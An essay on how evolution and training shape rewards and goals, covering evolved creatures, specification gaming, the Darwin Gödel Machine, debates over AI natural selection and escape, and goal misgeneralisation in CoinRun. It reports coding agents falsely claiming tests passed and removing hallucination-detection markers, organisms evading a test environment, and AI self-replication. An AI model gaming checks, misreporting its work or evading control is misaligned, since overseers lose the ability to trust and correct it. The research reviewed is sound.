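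Selection maintains an inherited reward value only while differences in that value affect reproduction. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) reports a simulation in which the evolved rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, and too much food stopped evolution. Learning can also interfere with selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning counteracted evolution in their population until they gave the creatures a reward for mating. Even then, learning kept poorly adapted creatures alive, which weakened selection against their faults.

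### The optimal reward problem

Which reward should evolution give a learner? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a mathematical problem:

*r*\* = arg max<sub>*r* ∈ *R*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)]

*R* is the set of possible reward functions, each of which gives a number to every state the creature can be in. A creature spends its life learning from one of them, *r*, and *h* is the complete history of that life. The fitness function *F* scores the history. E is the average score over many lives in a given range of environments, and "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average, *r*\*. The creature never receives *F*, so *r* and *F* need not be alike.

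In the boxes experiment, a creature lives on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in corners that change from one life to the next. A closed box contains food. When the creature opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the creature must eat immediately or the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the creature eats. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, with Q-learning as the creature's learning method. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In another, life lasted 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. This was the best reward function for the second version:

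| Situation | Reward | Added fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 1 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | 0 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | 0 |

During the first 10,000 steps the creature had nothing to eat, so the best reward it could get was the −0.01 for a half-open box. It learned to open boxes even though they were empty. When food appeared, it already knew how to open them, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Singh and colleagues compared it with creatures whose reward had one value for eating and another for everything else. Those creatures could not start learning that opening boxes led to food until step 10,000.

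The difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is useful too. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, so the creature eats more by going back and forth between the boxes than by waiting at one.

Someone who watched only the first half of the creature's life might call this play, or say that its goal was to open boxes. Animals behave similarly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes hungry rats that would rather explore unfamiliar places than eat, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploration stays rewarding without being paired with food again. This is evidence against psychologists' earlier view that exploration is rewarding only because it previously led to things like food, since a learned association would fade. The paper concludes that curiosity and hunger are not sharply distinct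 sources of reward, but differ in how directly the behaviour they reward leads to reproductive success.

In a second experiment, fitness was the amount of time a creature spent not hungry, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some creatures found relief from thirst so rewarding that they ate too little. Rewarding something that only indirectly improves fitness can therefore reduce fitness if the reward is too strong.

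### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

A creature that knew everything about its world and could plan its whole life would not need a special reward for opening boxes. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how the best reward depends on a learner's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird moves around three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can plan only a fixed number of moves ahead.

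Finding a route to the worm can require looking eight moves ahead. If the bird looks only four moves ahead, every route it considers may earn nothing, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken from the same square, which made it explore systematically. With this reward, some birds did as well as birds that looked two moves further ahead but were rewarded only for worms.

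The extra reward did not help a bird that could not plan at all, because it moved at random whatever its reward was. It also did not help a bird that planned eight or more moves ahead, because that bird already did as well as possible with a reward for worms alone. For such a bird, the reward could be the same as the designer's goal, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is true of unlimited agents in general.

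In another version, the bird could plan far ahead but saw a worm only when it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, whereas moving at random yielded 6 per 1,000 steps. With the best reward, which gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, it ate 75 per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for a bird that also kept track of where it had already looked.

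A mismatch between reward and fitness is therefore not always a failure of selection, since it may help a limited learner achieve higher fitness. The danger is that the learner's limits may change while its reward stays the same. If the bird with a strong taste for novelty became able to see distant worms, it would probably make detours and end up with less food. Soares fears a similar problem when an AI system becomes much more capable.

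### Where an animal's reward comes from

Nothing in nature awards points as a video game does. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* One answer is that evolution built in a reward function, much as the simulations do. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger, but doubt that fixed, automatic reactions can explain everything. For example, a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian.

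Juechems and Summerfield propose that the brain represents desired states, or *setpoints*, and that reward is a reduction in the distance to them. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to 2.24, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, so the water is worth nearly six times as much. Water becomes less valuable as the animal drinks. They suggest that people also learn new setpoints, for things like financial stability or moral worth. This would explain how people come to value things their ancestors never encountered, but not why someone acquires one setpoint rather than another.

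The simulations show that selection on fitness can favour a reward for something that isn't part of the fitness measure, and the reasons are easy to check. We can't learn from them how often this happened in nature or how much of human motivation is inherited. Singh and colleagues chose the fitness function and the list of possible rewards, then tried every reward on the list, whereas natural selection has to start from whatever already exists and may never reach the best reward. In the boxes experiment, reward could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so curiosity about anything else was impossible. Unlike people, the creatures also can't think about their own values.

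### When the world changes

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested evolved drives in conditions that were absent during their evolution. Metoyer gave a modern policy gradient learner four needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and operate doors or boxes. Meeting a need earned a reward on top of the reward for completing the task. An evolutionary search set the strength of each need and how quickly it returned after being met, using two tasks that involved finding a key and opening a door.

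The selected drives also helped on a new task with several doors. The average success rate during training was 46 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for learners that received only the task reward. Still, only 4 of 20 learners with the selected drives mastered the task, while all 20 did so with a hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests that opening any door satisfied the evolved drive for the rest of the attempt, before the learner reached the door that mattered, but this explanation is untested.

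Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that instantly set all four needs to zero. The average success rate fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below the 29 per cent for learners without any drives. The new action was so damaging because learners could get the full reward from their drives with their first action. That reward is the fall in the weighted sum of the squared needs. Every need starts at 0.5 and the weights add up to 2.558, so a learner can get at most 0.25 × 2.558, or 0.64, in one attempt. Without the new action, learners got about 0.59 by doing things that helped with the task.

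By the end of training, the learners chose this action on 8 per cent of steps, less often than chance, so they had not become fixated on it. A likelier explanation is that once the needs were empty, picking up the key earned no extra reward, so the learners lost the guidance that had led them to solve the task. The search could not have selected drives that resisted the reset, because it included no reset. Metoyer recommends including such shortcuts in the environments where rewards are selected, but this works only for shortcuts the designer has thought of.

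### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now also use language models to evolve rewards written as computer programs. In *R²E* (2026), a model combines the two best reward programs so far, with some changes, into a new one. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead evolves a schedule that shifts the balance between curiosity and the task reward during training. In the boxes experiment, by contrast, the reward stayed the same throughout a creature's life.

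In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) go further and set no task. Working at Google DeepMind, they evolve populations of reward programs and train a separate policy to maximise each one. One language model decides which programs to change and how, and another writes the new code. They then test every policy on every reward. A reward survives only if its own policy scores higher on it than all the others and beats random behaviour. Selection therefore favours rewards that a policy can learn to satisfy, whether or not the resulting behaviour is useful to anyone.

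With a simulated cheetah, this produced policies that ran backwards, crawled close to the ground or jumped up and down. In a card-handling world, one policy did so well on several other rewards that it eliminated them, and the population shrank until the models wrote new rewards. The evolved policies also helped on ten card tasks that had played no part in the evolution, where a learner that chose among 15 of them won 62 per cent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for twice as long. Bolouri and colleagues ran these experiments only in simulation, and warn that elsewhere the method could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in how people evaluate the results.

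## Evolved programs that pass the test and miss its purpose

Most evolutionary computing aims to produce a program or design that does a particular job. In each generation, the computer changes random parts of the candidates or combines two of them, then copies those that score best on a fitness function an engineer has written. The engineer needs to know how to score the results, but not how to do the job.

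*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolved programs and designs that surprised the researchers who ran the experiments. Lehman, Clune and colleagues say the most common surprise is probably a gap between what a researcher meant to select and what the score selected. They chose the stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories illustrate how this gap arises but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

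### Four gaps between score and purpose

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk or move like snakes. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and both could evolve. Sims scored the creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. When a rigid tower topples, its centre moves sideways by about half its height, so a 10-metre tower would average half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its movement.

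Fixing one flaw in a test can also leave another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The next winners had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air, which scored almost ten times as well as real jumping.

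GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This program would have failed a test that also checked whether the output contained every number in the input. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers eventually got working repairs in such cases by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

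In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The test had failed, but deleting the files gave that candidate no selective advantage because all the candidates scored the same.

Paul Layzell's experiment used real electronics. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. It had to work with ten transistors and no capacitors, although engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing. A computer connected the parts of each candidate through programmable switches and sampled its output for 2 milliseconds. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise, to get evolution started. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and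 its Implications*, give the score, which for all but very low frequencies was

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (25 − |25 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f* is the average frequency in kHz. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. A perfectly steady signal at 20 kHz would therefore get 80 per cent of the credit available for frequency.

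Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The score measured the circuit's output signal, but Layzell wanted a circuit that generated the signal itself.

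Sampling for longer, or testing the circuits away from computers, would probably have closed this gap. Bird and Layzell were more interested in the circuits having acquired a sensor nobody had given them. They point out that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand but rule out such discoveries. Even the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings, and some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

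Charles Ofria evolved digital organisms, which were programs that copied themselves, without a fitness function. They could copy faster by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and he didn't want improvements in copying speed to confuse the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

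Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They passed the test because they seemed not to copy, then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test. Finally, Ofria tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

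### Did any of these programs have a goal?

The collection often describes evolution as cheating or outwitting the researchers. Okasha would give up this kind of language because it treats the process of selection as an agent. The programs themselves are hardly better candidates for agents. A falling tower doesn't try to move quickly; if someone propped it up, it would just stand there. The sorting program always returns an empty list and contains nothing that represents the tests. On the historical account, the function of returning the empty list is to pass the tests, because that is why selection kept it, but having a function is not the same as having a goal.

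Ofria's organisms are a harder case because they behaved differently under test. Dennett's intentional stance works quite well here, because one could predict an organism's behaviour by supposing that it wanted to copy itself and knew when it was in danger. The change of inputs tested this explanation, since an organism that understood the danger might have looked for other signs that it was in the test environment. Nothing in the account suggests that any did. The population recovered because selection favoured different organisms, which performed the tasks only some of the time. A fixed reaction to certain inputs, like a rat's habit of pressing a lever, is enough to explain the original behaviour.

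Some evolved machines are better candidates for having goals. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Some backed up to the light, and others reached it by spinning. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds and was less likely to leave the robot stuck in a corner. These robots used their sensors to steer towards the light, so on the control account they had the goal the researchers intended, even though their methods were odd.

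Selection produced the four failures by trying many candidates and keeping whatever scored well. No candidate needed to represent the gap between the test and its purpose. A high score earned in an unintended way is therefore weak evidence that a program has the score, or anything else, as a goal.

### Language models that write the variants

Random changes to a program usually break it, so many researchers now use language models to write the changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) used this method to evolve *coding agents*, each made up of a language model and a surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions. Only the surrounding program evolves, while the language model stays fixed. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only if it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical,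 so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the resulting agent on a small set of programming tasks, and on more if it does well. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score.

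The experiments used two collections of programming tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems in existing Python software, and in Polyglot it must mostly write new code in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agents solved many more tasks than the initial agent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
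| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did about twice as well as the starting agent on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. An agent that had only found loopholes in SWE-bench would not have improved like this. The changes to its code were also sensible. For example, it could now replace specific text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

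When its input was very long, the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes falsely reported that it had run tests and that they had all passed. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that prevented this. Their system inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool's output. The maximum score was 2, for an agent that showed no such imitation and used tools every time it called the model.

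One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. But The Decoder reported that in some cases the system removed the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*. They had hidden the checking code from the agents because such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it.

That last detail separates these agents from GenProg's programs. Making a check's code visible doesn't make a random mutation more likely to disable it. If visibility makes a difference, the language model must be using what it reads to decide what to change. So the model's reasoning probably helped find the gap, and selection then favoured the result. But we still don't know why the model removed the markers. It may have been trying to raise its score, or to get rid of an error message without understanding what the markers were for. To tell these apart, researchers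 could explain the markers' purpose to the model and stop counting them towards the score. A model that had removed them only to raise its score would then have no reason to remove them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its own method of selecting parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. Keeping the tests out of an agent's reach is more important when the agent can edit more of the process.

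### AlphaEvolve and mathematics

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs to solve a problem. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Language models then modify the better programs, and the evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new mathematical constructions found this way. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find near-optimal solutions to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places.

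Mathematics suits this method because the score can sometimes measure exactly what the mathematician wants. Suppose the task is to fit 20 equal circles into a square and make them as large as possible. The evaluator can check that no circles overlap or cross the square's edge, then use the radius as the score. By contrast, a sorting program has to work on every possible list, but its tests cover only a few.

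The evaluator still has to be correct. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some candidates received perfect scores by applying a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulation recorded as zero. An evaluator for the circle problem could have a similar fault if rounding hid tiny overlaps. Exact arithmetic would prevent that.

An evaluator cannot check a requirement that nobody thought to include. One lens system in Lehman and colleagues' collection performed twice as well as the best known designs and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that would guide the system to valid solutions.

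*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. Only high-scoring programs that are also correct return to the population, so a very fast program that gives wrong answers is not used to produce new ones. The method is no longer confined to one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

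### Selection that nobody designs

Selection can also happen when nobody has chosen a score. In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for computing resources. Shorter programs took less processing time to copy. Parasites soon evolved that had no copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, other programs took processing time from the parasites, and cheats exploited programs that cooperated. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

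In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition could have a similar effect on AI systems. AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more widely than others. These are the conditions for natural selection, which often favours selfish traits. Hendrycks concludes that competition will tend to spread AI systems with selfish traits, even if nobody wants them.

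*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait "selfish" when its effect is to expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. It gives the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, which reduces human control.

Suppose two AI products start with equal numbers of customers. One is hard to replace once a company depends on it, and keeps 90 per cent of its customers each year. The other is easy to replace and keeps 70 per cent. If neither gains new customers, the first will have 78 per cent of the remaining customers after five years. This can happen even if its developers never intended to make it hard to replace and the system has no goal of staying in use.

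In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn that AI development may be moving from breeder to ecosystem scenarios, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as one sign of this.

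Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already objected to Hendrycks's argument in their paper *The Selfish Machine*. They say that developers breed AI systems much as farmers breed animals, and that domestication produces obedience rather than selfishness. They agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring. He thinks that if many companies and users select AI systems for different purposes, this resembles the history of dog breeding more than selection in the wild.

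Müller and his co-authors have two main replies. One is that farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, while developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI system deceive people or evade control. The other, summarised in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry answers the point about intelligence by noting that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can edit the software it runs on.

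I think Boudry and Friederich are right that current AI systems are bred, and that we can't assume they have the drives of wild animals. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sims, Layzell and the engineers who used GenProg had complete control over reproduction and still got results they didn't want. Boudry himself mentions that the pressure for helpful AI systems has made them sycophantic, which is the same kind of failure.

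Ofria's experiment supports the point about imperfect control. He deleted the fast copiers that his test detected, so only those it missed survived. He solved the problem only when he tracked copying speeds along each line of descent. Developers have no such direct measure of how an AI system will behave after release. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong mainly because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years. They did, but a hidden fault in one dog affects few people, while developers can give millions of people copies of the same model.

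Boudry also argues that language models do not really deceive anyone, because once a model is in use, its propagation doesn't depend on whether a deception succeeds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, propagation can depend on this, because an agent that raises its score by removing the markers is more likely to become a parent and pass on the trick. This happened in an isolated test environment with a record of every agent's ancestry, which makes such tricks easier to trace and remove.

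They also disagree about how soon AI could develop a drive for self-preservation. Boudry thinks such a drive would have to be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and his co-authors reply that AI systems can inherit what earlier versions learned and improve by design rather than through chance mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench in only 80 rounds, but it relied on a language model that already knew how to program, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a new drive could evolve.

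Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They say these abilities, which did not result from evolution, could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. If some escaped, he would expect a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

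A regulator would still need to know when breeding had turned into something else. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that this distinction will be hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system it runs in. A model that is harmless in a program that runs it once and deletes the results could be dangerous in one that lets it make modified copies of itself and keeps the copies that spread.

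## Two game-playing agents: the circling boat and the ignored coin

A network trained by reinforcement learning can fail to do what its designer intended even when training goes well. Sometimes the designer has chosen the wrong reward, which leads to reward hacking, much as in Sims's and Layzell's experiments with evolved designs. Even with the right reward, the network can learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward during training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it shows only when conditions change. Two experiments with video games illustrate the difference.

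### The boat race

Most people would say that the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on these points, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It went round in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

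Designers often add rewards along the way to a distant goal, because an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach the goal and so never learn from a reward for reaching it. DeepMind (2020) explains that these *shaping* rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, meaning that each position has a value Φ and a move from one position to another earns γΦ(new) − Φ(old). If Φ is the number of metres completed and γ is 1, a boat earns 100 by advancing 100 metres and loses 100 by going back, so a full circle earns nothing. Three targets worth 10 points each would instead give the boat 30 points for every circle.

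Under a 2022 definition of this failure, quoted in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a substitute reward is *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. The boat's score does this by ranking circling above finishing. But a single such pair is enough, so most imperfect scores would count as hackable, including many that cause no trouble in practice. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw looks instead at what happens when an agent pursues the score. Higher scores probably do go with better racing among people who race in the ordinary way, but pursuing points can lead an agent to behave in ways outside that range, where they no longer do. Laidlaw proposes pursuing the score while staying close to a reference behaviour, which here could be recorded human play.

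OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate people, having people rate its attempts, or working out a common-sense reward from many similar games. The last approach could mislead an agent if, for example, driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, because the agent might learn to treat it as minor even where the stakes are higher. More training on the same points would not have helped, because circling earned them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning did not correct the failures of language models in small grid worlds that researchers had designed to expose such faults.

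The boat may have steered towards the targets, or it may have repeated a practised circuit that happened to pass through them, and its score is not enough to tell which. Moving the targets to other parts of the lagoon would have helped to settle this.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted the agents to do. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

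After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that paid no attention to the coin would still sometimes run into it by chance, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Their agents missed it slightly less often. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the training, suggests that such a small advantage may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

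When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. The original levels had varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so nothing in them distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

The same thing happened in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest took one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying.

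Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that hacks its reward, as the boat did, scores well on that reward, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on its training reward once conditions have changed.

### Why a correct reward was not enough

Compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that simply goes right, and suppose that both are equally good at getting past obstacles:

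| Level | Reward for seeking the coin | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right end, beyond some lava | 10 | 10 |
| Training: coin at the right end, beyond two monsters | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin on a ledge halfway along | 10 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin by accident |

In the training levels, both agents can make the same moves and receive the same rewards at the same moments. Doubling the reward for the coin would double both agents' rewards. The rewards from these levels therefore can't be used to tell which agent the designer wanted.

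This is why correcting the reward would fix the boat but not the CoinRun agent. If OpenAI had rewarded finishing the race, a boat that finished would have scored higher than one that circled, and retraining could have favoured it, provided the boat finished often enough to learn from the reward. CoinRun's reward was already correct. The designer has to add levels in which an agent that seeks the coin behaves differently from one that heads for the end of the level, because the reward can favour one over the other only in those levels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can also occur in the same system. For example, a boat rewarded for finishing might train only on courses that end at a lighthouse, and later sail to the lighthouse when the finishing line was somewhere else.

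*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In its example, a system that learns from labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These differ only when the engineer would be wrong, and the training data contain no such cases.

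Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to pursue the position instead of the answer. This can also happen without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before calculating an answer. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

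### What determines the goal instead

If two policies earn the same reward, other factors determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that provide more frequent guidance. For example, an agent can go right without recognising a coin, and a maze has many opportunities to pick up a key before the agent opens the last chest.

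Simplicity depends on the network and the task, and is hard to judge by intuition. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it generalised by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained image-processing networks to find objects in mazes, but their agents generalised more by shape.

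The mix of situations in training can affect what an agent learns to pursue, even when the training data show what earns reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after it had destroyed all the monsters. It did this even though it had sometimes been rewarded for eating apples and never for collecting shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

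The order in which an agent learns things can matter too. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the runs they examined most closely, the cheese was in a random place in 60 per cent of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. After a long time it switched quite suddenly to heading for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest route. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have headed competently for the wrong place, although the reward was correct and the cheese was usually somewhere else.

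Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between performance and complexity. Roughly speaking, a policy is simple in their sense if many nearby settings of the network produce almost equally good results. Their average estimates of complexity rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They prove that for an idealised learner which has seen *n* episodes, a simpler policy can remain ahead of a better one as long as

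difference in complexity > (*n* / log *n*) × difference in regret

*Regret* is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose the difference in complexity is 200, about the same as between the second and third stages. If ignoring the cheese adds 0.1 to regret, the idealised learner switches to the better policy after about 20,000 episodes. If it adds only 0.01, because the cheese is rarely away from the corner, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, ignoring it adds no regret and the learner never switches. Real training differs from this idealised learner, and nobody has shown that it follows the formula, but the experiments confirmed that reward and complexity rise together in sudden steps.

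### Is "go right" a goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent reached the right-hand end of many different levels, by different routes and past different obstacles. This behavior meets the tests of the control account of goals quite well. But the agent's goal might have been to reach the wall at the end rather than to move right. To check this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

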